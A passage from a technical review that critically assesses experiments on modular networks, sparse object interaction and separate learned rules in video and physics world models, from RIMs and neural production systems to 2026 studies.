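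This suggests that perfect specialisation is not always the right goal. Mittal and colleagues had unlimited data, so each module could learn its rule from scratch. With limited data, a module that handles several similar tasks can learn from all their examples. In D'Amario and colleagues' experiments, even the modular networks could do very badly on new combinations when few combinations appeared in training, despite scoring close to 100% on familiar ones. Every training set had 210,000 images, so the shortage was of variety rather than images.

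### Do ordinary networks form reusable modules?

If monolithic networks developed reusable modules on their own, designers would have less reason to build modules in. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for such modules in trained networks. They froze a network's weights, then trained a mask, a set of on-off switches, one per weight, to keep only the weights a particular task needs.

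A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses weights if it applies the same ones whenever it computes the same function. Networks trained to both add and multiply showed some specialisation, particularly in their middle layers.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks reuse weights by training them to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. The networks in effect learned addition twice, although one set of weights would have been enough. When all the weights that a recurrent network used for a + b were removed, its accuracy on that sum fell to 2%, but its accuracy on c + d stayed at 100%. The same test on a network without recurrence left accuracy at 20% on a + b and 94% on c + d.

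Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in routing. To reuse one adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, then send each answer to the right output. An ordinary network has to do this with the same kind of weights that do the addition. They found that whether two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation.

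The researchers also used masks on SCAN, the artificial command language. They first trained networks on a random sample of all command types, so the networks had learned to handle "jump" in combination with other words. They then trained a mask on only the "jump" split's training set, in which "jump" appears alone. With the other weights removed, the networks failed on many combinations they had previously handled. In the recurrent network's output layer, the mask had removed almost half of the weights for the jump action. A network with a general rule for "twice" shouldn't need extra weights for "jump twice". But training a mask is also a kind of learning, so some of the failure may come from the mask fitting its limited examples too closely.

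These results support sharing rules between objects. They give less support to having several separate rules, because the networks already specialised to some extent. They also come from fairly small networks trained on narrow tasks.

Dividing a network into parts doesn't ensure specialisation. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two small networks that each received one handwritten digit. The combined network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. The halves therefore needed to share only whether each digit was odd or even. On two of three measures, they specialised in their own digits only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them existed, so a moderate limit on communication may do little to encourage specialisation. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization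 in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that specialisation appears only if the environment has meaningfully separable features, and mainly when the network's resources are tight.

### Remedies for collapse and poor routing

Recent methods can prevent collapse, at least on image classification. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divide a layer into groups of neurons and let only the most strongly responding group act on each image. They add two terms to the training objective:

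L = L_task + α × [average H(q(x)) − H(q̄)]

Here q(x) gives the probabilities of the groups for one image, q̄ is their average over a batch of images, and H is entropy, which is high when probabilities are evenly spread. The first term in the brackets favours a confident choice for each image. The second favours equal use of the groups across the batch, which counteracts collapse.

On a set of 100 image classes, accuracy was within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. When Rossigneux and Haroun let all the groups act during training and selected one only afterwards, the groups still specialised but came to depend on one another.

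However, modules can be used equally without being divided correctly. In Mittal and colleagues' task, one module could handle positive values of x₁ and another negative values, regardless of the rule, and both added terms would be satisfied. Equal use can also work against the correct division when some rules are rare. If 95% of updates to the balls are free motion and 5% are collisions, the second term pushes two modules towards half the updates each, so both would have to learn free motion. The image classes have no known rules behind them, and Rossigneux and Haroun did not test new combinations.

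*SpecDrop* (2026) supplies the division from outside, using category labels to decide which parts of a network to use. This routing raised accuracy from 63.1% to 79.2% on a set of small images. Only the routed version receives the label, so part of the gain may come from information the label gives about the answer. Routing made no real difference on a large collection of text, where the categories are less distinct. As with Mittal and colleagues' assigned modules, the benefit depends on having a good division.

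Training can also discover a division when the inputs fall into clear clusters. *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a method that alternates between assigning clusters to experts and training the experts. On a toy task with one ring-shaped cloud of points and one straight cloud, it recovered the ideal assignment for two experts in 20 rounds. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that gradient-based training can find hidden clusters under certain conditions. In the proof, the router learns while the experts are still weakly specialised, and the experts then start afresh on the inputs they receive. This makes it more plausible in principle that training can succeed, but rules of interaction need not form such clusters. For example, two balls can collide anywhere on the table, at any speed and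 whatever their colours.

Choosing the right modules in a new situation is a further problem. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) studied robot controllers that take images and instructions as input. Their experts learned different skills, such as grasping, and the controllers reused these skills across tasks. One expert could grasp even in a task for which the router had never selected it. But the learned router failed to combine the skills correctly in new ways, and the controllers did better when the researchers chose the experts by hand.

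## The first video-prediction experiments

A network that learns from video is given no labels for the rules, and it has to find the objects before it can predict how they will move. Between 2019 and 2021, the Montreal group tested Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, SCOFF and the neural production system on videos of balls, blocks and simple games. These models usually beat the alternatives, and their lead was often larger when the test had more objects or longer rollouts than the training data.

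The results bear on three separate claims: that it helps to represent objects separately, to limit which objects interact, and to have several rules instead of one. Most of the experiments changed at least two of these features at once.

### Modular networks against undivided ones

Goyal and colleagues compared Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, a modular network, with an LSTM, a standard non-modular recurrent network, on videos of bouncing balls. Each model received 15 real frames and then predicted later frames from its own output. In one test the models trained on videos of four balls and had to predict videos of six to eight. In another they trained on six to eight and had to predict four. The modular network's predictions were closer to the true images in both tests. Doubling the LSTM's size from 256 to 512 units hardly changed the gap, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the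 LSTM's worse predictions.

The error measure compares the predicted and true brightness of each pixel. Goyal and colleagues found it unreliable after about ten predicted frames, probably because a ball drawn slightly out of place can add as much error as one drawn on the wrong side of the image. A third test hid part of the scene behind a "curtain". Both the modular network and the LSTM tracked balls through the hidden region without difficulty.

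In a harder version of the task, the network received only small crops of each frame. After training on three moving balls, it predicted one step ahead better than the LSTM with unfamiliar numbers of balls, from one to six. Rahaman and colleagues later used crops to test their spatially structured modules. Some competing models did equally well or better on the training distribution, but they performed less well when the number of available crops changed.

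An LSTM has no modules, selective activation or attention, so these comparisons cannot show which of the three mattered. In a side experiment that comes closer to separating them, Goyal and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert controlling a simulated running robot, using rendered images as input, and then disturbed the robot's joints during the test.

| Network | Reward, undisturbed | Reward, disturbed |
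|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5,400 | 2,500 |
| Six modules, all active | 5,500 | 2,700 |
| Six modules, three active at each step | 5,300 | 3,800 |

Dividing the network into modules made little difference until only half of them could be active at once. This is evidence for application sparsity, but the effect was inconsistent. For handwritten digits at a higher resolution than in training, classification accuracy was 31% with six active modules, 22% with five and 38% with four.

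Goyal and colleagues found that SCOFF, the later model whose object files share a set of rules called schemata, also predicted bouncing balls well. Its errors after 10 and 30 predicted frames were lower than those of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms and of a GRU, another standard recurrent network. Its lead over the GRU grew with the number of balls and the length of the rollout. The comparison with Recurrent Independent Mechanisms gives some evidence that sharing rules between objects helps. However, each model was trained and tested on the same kind of scene, with four object files for four balls and eight for six to eight balls. The experiment therefore shows that SCOFF can learn crowded scenes, but it doesn't test whether SCOFF can transfer what it learns on simple scenes to crowded ones.

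When a single ball accelerated, moved at a constant velocity or wandered at random, SCOFF settled on a different schema for each kind of motion after about five frames. When Goyal and colleagues gave the model ten schemata for scenes of six to eight balls, it used only four by the end of training and was about as accurate as a model given four.

Another experiment tested selectable rules largely without the rest of the proposal. An agent using a SCOFF network had to find an object in a maze of rooms. The network had four schemata but only one object file, so there were no separate object states to interact. The agent trained in rooms of 6 × 6 squares and was tested in rooms of 10 × 10. It succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 56% for a GRU and 74% for a larger GRU with as many parameters as SCOFF. Making the GRU larger therefore closed 18 of the 26 percentage points between it and SCOFF.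 The remaining 8 points may come from the schemata or from SCOFF's attention to the input.

SCOFF was also tested on intuitive physics. The training videos showed balls rolling realistically behind a wall. In some test videos, a ball vanished, changed shape or jumped to another place while hidden, and the model had to assign these videos a lower probability than realistic ones. Its error rates for the three changes, in that order, were 0.34, 0.35 and 0.42 over three runs, where guessing gives about 0.5. A network with a shared relational memory had error rates of 0.43, 0.39 and 0.46. The difference between the models for changes of shape was within the spread between runs. The test requires a model to detect violations of familiar rules, but not to apply those rules to a new situation.

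### A more controlled comparison

Didolkar and colleagues tested the neural production system with a better design. They took existing models that represented objects, kept the encoder, and replaced the part in which objects interact. Any difference in the results is then less likely to come from how the network finds the objects. The table lists their video experiments.

| Task | Model they modified | Hardest test | Training runs |
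|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured bouncing balls | SCOFF++ | Six to eight balls after training on four | 2 |
| Coloured bouncing balls | OP3 | Six to eight balls after training on four | Not given |
| Falling stacks | RPIN | 30 predicted steps after training on 15 | 15 |
| Block-pushing | C-SWM | 10 predicted steps after training on single steps | Not given |
| Atari games | C-SWM | 10 predicted steps after training on single steps | 50 |
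| Moving sprites | OP3 | None outside the training conditions | 3 |

C-SWM is the dense graph network by Kipf and colleagues. OP3 also uses a graph network, and RPIN uses a convolutional version. SCOFF++ is a variant of SCOFF that Didolkar and colleagues made for the comparison. It has a better encoder, based on Slot Attention, and only one schema. Each object file interacts with all the others through attention.

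### More balls than in training

In the first experiment, the networks had to predict a mask for each ball in the next frame, meaning the set of pixels that the ball would cover. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of dividing an image into groups of pixels. It starts from RI, the fraction of pixel pairs that both divisions treat in the same way, either putting the two pixels together or keeping them apart. It then corrects for chance:

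ARI = (RI − E) / (1 − E)

E is the value of RI expected from random groups of the same sizes. If the divisions agree on 95% of the pairs and would agree on 90% by chance, the score is 0.5. A perfect division scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

| Model | Four balls | Six to eight balls |
|---|---|---|
| SCOFF | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| SCOFF++, dense interaction | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Production system, parallel | 0.78 | 0.20 |
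| Production system, sequential | 0.85 | 0.36 |

The sequential version and SCOFF++ scored almost the same with four balls. With six to eight, the sequential version scored 0.09 higher. All the models did badly on the crowded scenes, though, and the sequential version's score fell by 58%. The averages come from only two runs, and Didolkar and colleagues report no spread for them.

Changing from SCOFF to SCOFF++ raised the four-ball score from 0.28 to 0.84, a far larger effect than changing from dense interaction to rules, even though SCOFF++ has only one schema. A good encoder therefore mattered much more on this task than having several schemata to choose from. The score also cannot be used to tell whether a network predicted a collision wrongly or put two balls in the same slot. Since a ball usually moves only a short way between frames, finding and separating the balls may account for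 most of the score.

The parallel version did worse than SCOFF++ on both tests. It has the same contextual sparsity as the sequential version, so that alone cannot explain why the sequential version did better. Didolkar and colleagues attribute the difference to application sparsity. Collisions are rare, and the sequential version applies rules to fewer balls at each step. This makes sense because the recurrent part of SCOFF++ still handles each ball's own motion, so the rules are needed only for interactions. The sequential version can also apply several rules in succession, which may have helped.

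Both versions had ten rules in this experiment. Without a version that had one rule, the result says nothing about whether ten were useful.

In the comparison with OP3, the sequential version had five rules and three stages per time step.

| Model | Four balls | Six to eight balls |
|---|---|---|
| OP3, dense interaction | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 0.14 ± 0.10 |
| OP3 with sequential rules | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.34 ± 0.08 |

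The gap was 0.19 with four balls and 0.20 with six to eight, so sparse rules helped almost as much in familiar scenes as in crowded ones. In the SCOFF++ comparison, by contrast, almost all of the advantage appeared in the crowded scenes.

Didolkar and colleagues also show which slots and rules a three-rule network selected during one video. The network applied most of its updates to two balls that were touching or about to touch and none to a stationary ball, which looks sensible. It used one rule for the background and the other two for balls, but the example does not show one rule for collisions and another for free motion.

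### Longer predictions of falling stacks

In the second task, three stacked objects fall under gravity. The network receives the first frame and predicts each object's bounding box, the smallest rectangle around it, at every later step. Didolkar and colleagues replaced RPIN's interaction step with rules. Because that step uses convolution, which preserves spatial information, they built the rules from convolutional networks too.

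| Model | 15 steps, as in training | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RPIN, dense interaction | 1.254 ± 0.008 | 6.38 ± 0.33 |
| Production system, parallel | 1.250 ± 0.007 | 5.41 ± 0.45 |
| Production system, sequential | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 5.80 ± 0.15 |

At the trained length, the parallel version's advantage over RPIN was a negligible 0.3%. At double the length, its error was 15% lower than RPIN's. With 15 runs per model, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the ± values are standard deviations. This is some of the paper's better evidence for a benefit outside the training range. The sequential version had the highest error at 15 steps but beat RPIN at 30.

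Here the parallel version beat the sequential one, the reverse of the result with balls. Didolkar and colleagues point out that stacked objects touch their neighbours most of the time, so the model has to update more of them at each step, which favours the parallel version.

Didolkar and colleagues attribute the parallel version's advantage over RPIN to contextual sparsity, since each object is affected only by those it touches. That is plausible for the top and bottom objects, but the middle one touches two others, and the parallel version can read only one of them in a round. Unlike RPIN, the modified model also has two ordinary rules and can leave an object unchanged. It selected the null rule for the bottom object most of the time, which is consistent with that object usually staying still. The illustration of these selections counts all the ordinary rules as one, so it doesn't show whether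 they had different functions.

This is the only video task on which Didolkar and colleagues report the effect of varying the number of rules. They tried one, two, four and six. The parallel version had the lowest error with two rules and the sequential version with four. A single rule did worse than the best small set, which is some support for having several. But each new rule adds parameters, and they attribute the poor results with too few rules to a lack of capacity, so a single larger rule might have done as well. They suggest that surplus rules act as noise during training. In SCOFF, by contrast, surplus schemata did no harm.

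The table shows the best results over the four settings. RPIN had no equivalent setting to vary, so picking the best of several attempts could explain part of a very small advantage, such as the one at 15 steps.

### Pushing blocks with a single rule

Ke and colleagues designed the third task as part of a benchmark for learning causal relations from images. Blocks sit on a 5 × 5 grid. Each block's colour determines its weight, but the network has to learn which colours are heavy. An action pushes one block up, down, left or right. If that block meets a lighter one with a free cell beyond it, both move. If the other block is heavier, neither moves.

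In an experiment with five blocks, Didolkar and colleagues compared C-SWM's graph network with a sequential production system that had one rule. They chose one rule to make the comparison fair, because a graph network also applies the same function to every pair of objects. The experiment therefore tests sparse interaction, but it cannot show that separate rules help.

The main measure was hits at rank 1. The network predicts the slots after a series of actions, and the encoder computes the slots from the true final image. The prediction counts as a hit if it is closer to the encoder's slots than any of the other reference states are. A second measure, the mean reciprocal rank, gives partial credit, so fourth place scores 1/4. The sparse model did better than the dense one on both measures after one, five and ten steps.

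Didolkar and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. A dense network changes all five slots at every step, so it makes 50 changes in ten steps. The production system, with a single stage per step, makes ten. If every change adds a small error, the dense network accumulates five times as much. A dense network could learn from data to leave stationary blocks alone, but the sequential version has this built in. The explanation concerns application sparsity more than contextual sparsity, and it depends on most of the scene staying still.

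More stages per step generally improved the sparse model, possibly because a successful push moves two blocks and a single stage can change only one slot. The network with the fewest updates was therefore not the best, even in an environment that suits sparse updates unusually well.

### A dense model that also beat the graph network

Ke and colleagues' own experiments complicate the interpretation. They compared four kinds of world model: two monolithic ones (an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder), C-SWM's graph network, and a modular model. The modular model used a separate network for each object, so the objects did not share one rule, and it also lacked contextual sparsity.

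All the models trained on 1,000 sequences of random actions. The graph network did well at both prediction and reaching target arrangements with three blocks, but its performance dropped sharply with five. The modular model held up best, although its ranking scores after ten steps also fell, from above 90 with three blocks to about 50 with five.

In block-pushing, a dense model with separate networks beat the graph network in one paper, and a sparse model with one shared rule beat it in the other. So the graph network's poor result is not enough to show that dense interaction was its weakness. Neither paper compares the two winning models with each other.

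Ke and colleagues suggest that the modular model had an advantage because it could represent directed relations, while they describe the graph network's as undirected. But C-SWM's message function takes the sender's and receiver's states in a fixed order, so it can in principle learn that weight matters in only one direction. Another possible explanation is that every episode used the same set of shapes, so the modular model could train a dedicated network for each one. That approach would fail if a sixth block appeared, because it would have no network.

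In one of their tests, the blocks were all shades of the same colour, and darker blocks were heavier. The models had to predict what would happen with blocks in shades that had not appeared in training. The graph network and the modular model both did much better than the monolithic models. The first two handle interaction differently, but both represent each object with its own vector. The result therefore supports representing objects separately, but it doesn't favour sparse interaction or separate rules.

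In the benchmark's colour-changing environment, the modular model performed best on nearly every causal graph. The simplest graphs were colliders, in which changing one block affects at most one other. On these, both the modular model and the monolithic autoencoder outperformed the graph network. This fits poorly with Ke and colleagues' summary that graph networks and modular models both handle pairwise interactions better than monolithic models. Every model did worse on chains.

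Ke and colleagues also found that models with good prediction scores did not reliably succeed at tasks. In block-pushing, most models had fairly good ranking scores, but most did only slightly better than random actions at reaching a target arrangement, especially with more blocks. Didolkar and colleagues used the same kind of ranking scores to evaluate the production system on blocks and Atari games, and they did not test whether its better predictions helped an agent choose actions.

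### Atari games and moving sprites

For Atari games, Didolkar and colleagues again replaced C-SWM's graph network with sequential rules. They collected 1,000 training episodes for each game from an agent that acted at random. The sparse model had the higher average score across Pong, Space Invaders, Freeway, Breakout and QBert. The table shows the percentage of hits at rank 1 for the two games they report separately.

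| Game and model | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, sparse | 44.1 | 22.3 | 15.6 |
| Pong, dense | 30.4 | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| Space Invaders, sparse | 61.3 | 32.8 | 21.4 |
| Space Invaders, dense | 68.8 | 21.7 | 14.7 |

The spread around these averages ranges from about 4 to 12 percentage points. If this is the standard deviation over the 50 runs, most of the averages are accurate to within a point or two. In that case, chance is unlikely to explain either the sparse model's lead in Pong or the dense model's lead on one-step predictions in Space Invaders.

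The reversal in Space Invaders fits the explanation that errors accumulate. Many objects can move at once in that game, so a sparse model that updates only a few may miss some of the changes in the next frame. Over several steps, it may still predict more accurately because it adds fewer errors. After ten steps, even the better model's predictions were closest to the true state at most about a fifth of the time.

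The last dataset, Sprites-MOT, shows shapes that move across the image and sometimes hide one another. The shapes don't interact physically, so the task tests tracking. Didolkar and colleagues gave OP3 ten rules and three stages per time step. The main measure was tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) / objects

A miss is a real object that no predicted mask matches, and a false positive is a predicted mask with no matching object. An identity switch happens when a mask starts following a different object. The sums run over all frames.

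| Measure | OP3 | OP3 with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy (higher is better) | 89.1 ± 5.1 | 90.7 ± 5.2 |
| Misses (lower is better) | 3.7 ± 2.2 | 2.5 ± 0.1 |
| False positives (lower is better) | 6.8 ± 2.9 | 6.2 ± 3.5 |
| Identity switches (lower is better) | 0.40 ± 0.00 | 0.58 ± 0.02 |

The difference in tracking accuracy is well within the spread over three runs. The rules reduced the average number of misses and how much that number varied between runs, but they also increased identity switches. Didolkar and colleagues argue that sparse updates should still help with occlusion because only the hidden object needs special treatment. The results are compatible with this argument but give it little support.

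### How far the results support sparse rules

Didolkar and colleagues conclude that sparse, dynamic interaction worked better than dense interaction on the problems they considered, which fairly describes most of their results. In five of the six comparisons, the version they recommend for the task had the better average in at least one test. The sixth, on sprites, was roughly a tie. Unlike the earlier comparisons with LSTMs and GRUs, these used the same kind of encoder for both models.

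The gains were often largest outside the training conditions. On falling stacks, the parallel version matched RPIN at the trained length and was 15% better at twice that length. In Space Invaders, the sparse model was worse on short rollouts but better on longer ones. Bengio's group had predicted that a useful inductive bias would matter most when the test differs from the training data. The main exception is the comparison of OP3 with and without rules on bouncing balls.

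Didolkar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between the parallel and sequential versions requires knowing the structure of the environment beforehand, and they leave a method that chooses automatically to future work. The wrong choice was less accurate than keeping the existing model with dense interaction. The parallel version did worse than that model on balls, and the sequential version did worse on stacks at the trained length. The designer must also choose the number of rules, which ranged from one to ten across their video experiments. On stacks, too many rules increased the error.

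Goyal and Bengio co-authored the causal benchmark and all the papers on these early models, so agreement between those papers is not independent confirmation.

### Comparisons that would separate the claims

The experiments leave out several controls that would have made the results easier to interpret.

| Missing comparison | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| One large rule against several small ones, with the same total size and the same sparse selection | The benefit of separate rules from the benefit of extra parameters |
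| Several selectable rules with dense interaction | The benefit of separate rules from that of sparse interaction |
| A graph network that links each object only to its nearest neighbour | The benefit of few links from that of learning which links to use |
| The same models given the objects' true positions and velocities | Errors about motion from errors in finding the objects |
| Separate scores for steps with and without a collision | Learning the collision law from predicting free motion |
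| Training that withholds particular pairings of object and interaction | Recombination from extrapolation |

The first two matter most for the claim about separate rules. A network with several rules might do better only because it is larger, and the advantage of a sparse, modular network might come entirely from sparsity. The second possibility is realistic because a single sparse rule beat the dense model in the block-pushing experiment.

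The last control matters most for systematic generalisation. The production system's transfer tests on video all used more objects or longer rollouts, which are forms of extrapolation. None tested, for example, collisions between red and green balls after training that showed both colours only in other collisions. Under the argument for reusable rules, the model should succeed on this kind of test.

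The bouncing-ball videos already had coloured balls, so such a test would have needed only a different selection of training data. Block-pushing would suit it even better, because colour determines weight and shape is irrelevant. Didolkar and colleagues point out that a model which wrongly associates shape with weight should do worse. But colours vary at random between episodes, so shape does not predict weight in the training data. If five colours are assigned at random to five shapes, there are 120 possible assignments, and each would appear about eight times on average in 1,000 training episodes. A stricter test would make the triangle heavy in every training episode and light in the test.

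## Later tests of sparse interaction between objects

Later studies, most from 2025 and 2026, make some of the comparisons missing from the 2021 experiments. Researchers have compared sparse models with dense ones that receive the same object states, switched sparsity off within a single model, and tested models that combine several experts with dense interaction. The results give fairly good support for leaving most objects unchanged and for ignoring irrelevant ones. The support for separate rules is weaker, and only a few of the studies test new combinations.

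### Predicting which boxes will move

Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, simulated a table with a robot pusher and three, five or eight boxes. Their models receive the true positions, angles and velocities rather than images, and predict the position and angle of every box one step later.

The sparse model applies the same two small networks to each box. One network, the gate, decides whether the box will move, and the other computes how far:

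p̂ᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t) + gᵢΔᵢ

Here pᵢ is the position and angle of box i, gᵢ is 0 or 1, and Δᵢ is the predicted change. When the gate is 0, the model copies the box's state exactly, much like the null rule in a neural production system. The gate learns from labels showing which boxes moved. Both networks also receive a summary of all the other boxes, so the model has application sparsity but not contextual sparsity.

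The dense comparison is a single network that takes in the whole table and predicts every new position from scratch. It has 9 to 11 times as many parameters as the sparse model, but its one-step error was 2.5 to 4.6 times larger, and the gap was even wider after a 20-step rollout. The errors below combine metres and radians.

| Boxes | Sparse model's error | Error if nothing moves | Dense error divided by sparse error |
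|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.373 | 0.277 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.293 | 0.180 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 0.182 | 0.108 | 6.4 |

The third column shows a "no change" baseline, which predicts that every box stays where it is. This baseline beat the sparse model in all three cases, even though it does not model pushing.

The baseline does well because few boxes move. Its error is almost zero on boxes that stay still, so dividing its overall error by its error on moving boxes gives the share that moved. For one-step predictions with eight boxes, that share is 0.081 / 0.470, or about 17%. The same calculation gives between one and one and a half moving boxes per step at every table size. The dense network's large errors therefore came mostly from predicting movement for boxes that stayed still.

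On the boxes that did move, the sparse model's one-step error was 0.312 with three boxes and 0.466 with eight, compared with 0.348 and 0.470 for the baseline. Giving the model the exact set of boxes that would move did not help. It was far better at predicting which boxes would move than how they would move, and Thakkar and colleagues call it "a change detector that avoids corruption, not an accurate mover predictor". *AnyGoal* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Learned models of motion through free space often transferred to new combinations of states and actions, but models of motion involving a lot of contact transferred much less well, even when given the physical state directly.

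Thakkar and colleagues also used the models to plan pushes that would bring one of three boxes to a goal. At first both models failed every time, because the planner considered situations unlike those in training. After retraining on more varied data, the sparse model succeeded in 23% of attempts and the dense one in none. Random pushes succeeded in 15%, which was not statistically significantly different from the sparse model's result. The same planner succeeded every time with a perfect simulator.

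### Why both baselines are needed

The sparse and dense models differ in more than the gate. The sparse model shares one pair of networks among all the boxes, and it predicts changes instead of new positions. Thakkar and colleagues added these features one at a time and measured the one-step error in a single training run.

| Model | 3 boxes | 5 boxes | 8 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for the whole table | 0.367 | 0.318 | 0.354 |
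| Shared network per box, predicts position | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.187 |
| Shared network per box, predicts change | 0.221 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| The same with a gate | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.081 |
| No change | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.081 |

The gate cut the remaining error by 39% to 49%, which is good evidence for application sparsity in scenes where little moves. But handling each box separately had already removed more error in absolute terms (0.167 compared with 0.078 for the gate, with eight boxes). Someone comparing only the first and fourth rows would mistakenly attribute both reductions to sparsity.

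The same problem affects the test with a different number of boxes. That test used F1, which is high when a model finds most of the boxes that move and raises few false alarms. The sparse model scored 0.832 on the number of boxes it had trained on and 0.827 on other numbers, so it kept 99.4% of its score. This result also comes from one training run and covers only movement detection, which was the model's strength.

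The dense network could not be run on this test because its input has a fixed size, so the result shows that a network shared among boxes can transfer to other numbers of boxes, but not that the gate helps. The two ungated per-box models would have made a better comparison. They also use a summary of all the other boxes, and their design should allow any number of boxes, but Thakkar and colleagues report them only on the number used in training. A graph network or a transformer would also have been a suitable comparison.

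A sparse model may beat a dense one only because it leaves more boxes unchanged, so comparing it with a "no change" baseline shows whether it has learned anything about motion. It may also transfer to larger scenes only because it treats all boxes alike, and comparing it with a dense model that accepts any number of boxes would show whether sparsity adds anything. The "no change" baseline would also be useful in the 2021 block-pushing task, where most blocks stay still.

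### Learning which objects affect one another

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, limited which objects can influence each other. They started from a transformer in which every object attends to every other. For each pair of objects, their model draws a link that is either on or off:

Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the query from object i, kⱼ is the key from object j, and σ converts the score into a probability. If the link is off, object i receives nothing directly from object j in that layer, but object j can still affect it indirectly across several layers. For example, if the first layer passes information from red to green and the second from green to blue, red affects blue without a direct link. Lei and colleagues therefore count every path through the layers. Training minimises the number of paths while keeping the prediction error no higher than that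 of a fully connected model.

The main comparison was a dense transformer that received the same object states. In the two simulated environments, those states came from the objects' true outlines. Lei and colleagues also used real traffic recordings, where the task was to predict how one car would move.

| Environment | Prediction error, sparse and dense | Wrong links per scene, sparse and dense |
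|---|---|---|
| Modified Pong | 8.60 and 8.83 | 1.51 and 6.37 |
| Physics simulation | 246.6 and 265.5 | 1.17 and 6.29 |
| Traffic | 0.52 and 0.51 | 6.84 and 10.6 |

Sparsity had little effect on prediction on familiar data, as expected, since the method aims only to match the dense model's error. It strongly affected whether the links were correct, although for traffic, people had judged which links were correct.

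Having the correct links makes a model more robust when the scene changes. Lei and colleagues removed vehicles that human labels marked as not affecting the car. The dense transformer's error changed by 33% on average, and the sparse model's by less than 22%. They also tested a transformer that attends only to the nearest neighbours, a control that the 2021 experiments lacked. It was more robust than the dense transformer but less robust than the model with learned links. Distance is a poor guide to which vehicles matter, since one far ahead may affect the car more than a close one in the opposite lane.

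Another test required a form of recombination. The models trained on versions of Pong with one rule changed at a time, such as how the ball or a paddle moves, and then had to adapt to several changes at once from five example sequences. The sparse model had the lowest error, but it adapted by fitting a single vector that describes the change, while the dense transformer retrained its weights. The advantage may therefore come from the method of adaptation rather than from sparse links.

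Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, also learn links that vary over time, and they test them on robot tasks. Leaving out random noise, their model assumes that objects change as follows:

dᵢ(t+1) = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

The vector d holds properties that change, such as position; c holds fixed properties, such as colour and mass; and a is the robot's action. The sum covers only the objects linked to object i at that moment. The two functions resemble the free-motion and collision rules for the balls, but the model always applies the first and adds the second for each link, instead of selecting one of the two.

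Feng and colleagues tested their agent on object attributes, combinations of attributes and combinations of skills held out from training. In a simulated kitchen with new combinations of skills, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 65% for EIT, an object-based agent without a world model, and 59% for DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent that does not divide the scene into objects. In a task of pushing cubes and operating switches with new attributes, however, its success rate of 91% was below that of EIT (92%) and TD-MPC2, another world-model agent (95%).

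These agents differ in many ways, so a narrower experiment gives better evidence about sparsity. Feng and colleagues ran one on Libero, a set of household robot tasks, replacing the learned links with a graph that always connects every object.

| Links between objects | Success on a single task | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 81% | 70% |
| Always all connected | 63% | 52% |

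Sparse links added 18 percentage points in both columns. The gain was hardly larger with new combinations than without them, although the argument for sparse rules predicts that it should be. Some of the gain may also come from planning rather than prediction, because the agent's high-level policy chooses which objects should interact next, and that choice means little if the model treats all objects as always interacting.

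### Hiding objects during training

A model can learn about interactions without any limit on which objects interact. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used a transformer with dense attention and no explicit rules or graph. During training, but not at test time, they hid the recent states of some objects, leaving only the earliest state to identify each one. The network had to reconstruct the hidden states as well as predict future ones. If a ball is hidden, for example, the network cannot just continue its path and has to work out from the other balls what happened to it.

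The baseline was the same network trained without hiding any slots. Both versions answered questions about videos of colliding objects, including counterfactual questions about what would have happened without a particular object. Hiding four of the seven slots raised accuracy on the counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different slot encoder, hiding two slots raised it from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

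Hiding objects also raised planning success from 76.0% to 88.7% on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. DINO-WM, a dense world model that represents each image as 196 patches instead of a few objects, succeeded 91.3% of the time but took more than eight times as long to plan. These tests show that a dense model's poor handling of interactions can come from how it was trained. All of them used familiar conditions, so they don't show whether hiding objects improves systematic generalisation.

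*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) found that the gain on Push-T depended on a weak encoder. Nam and colleagues' encoder often split one object between slots or mixed it with the background. With an encoder that kept objects apart, the network succeeded 84.7% of the time with no objects hidden. The original method, which hides objects and supplies readings of the robot's position, reached 85.3%. Without those readings, hiding objects made planning worse with either encoder. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* did not repeat the question-answering experiment, so the larger gains there may still hold.

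They also tested planning in changed scenes. When objects looked unfamiliar, the slot-based model kept the highest success rate, and DINO-WM's rate fell only moderately. A model trained from scratch on whole images did much worse. DINO-WM has no slots, but like the slot-based model it uses an image encoder pretrained on many images. Much of the robustness therefore seems to come from pretraining, and less of it from representing objects. Every model failed when an object's shape changed, because shape affects what happens on contact.

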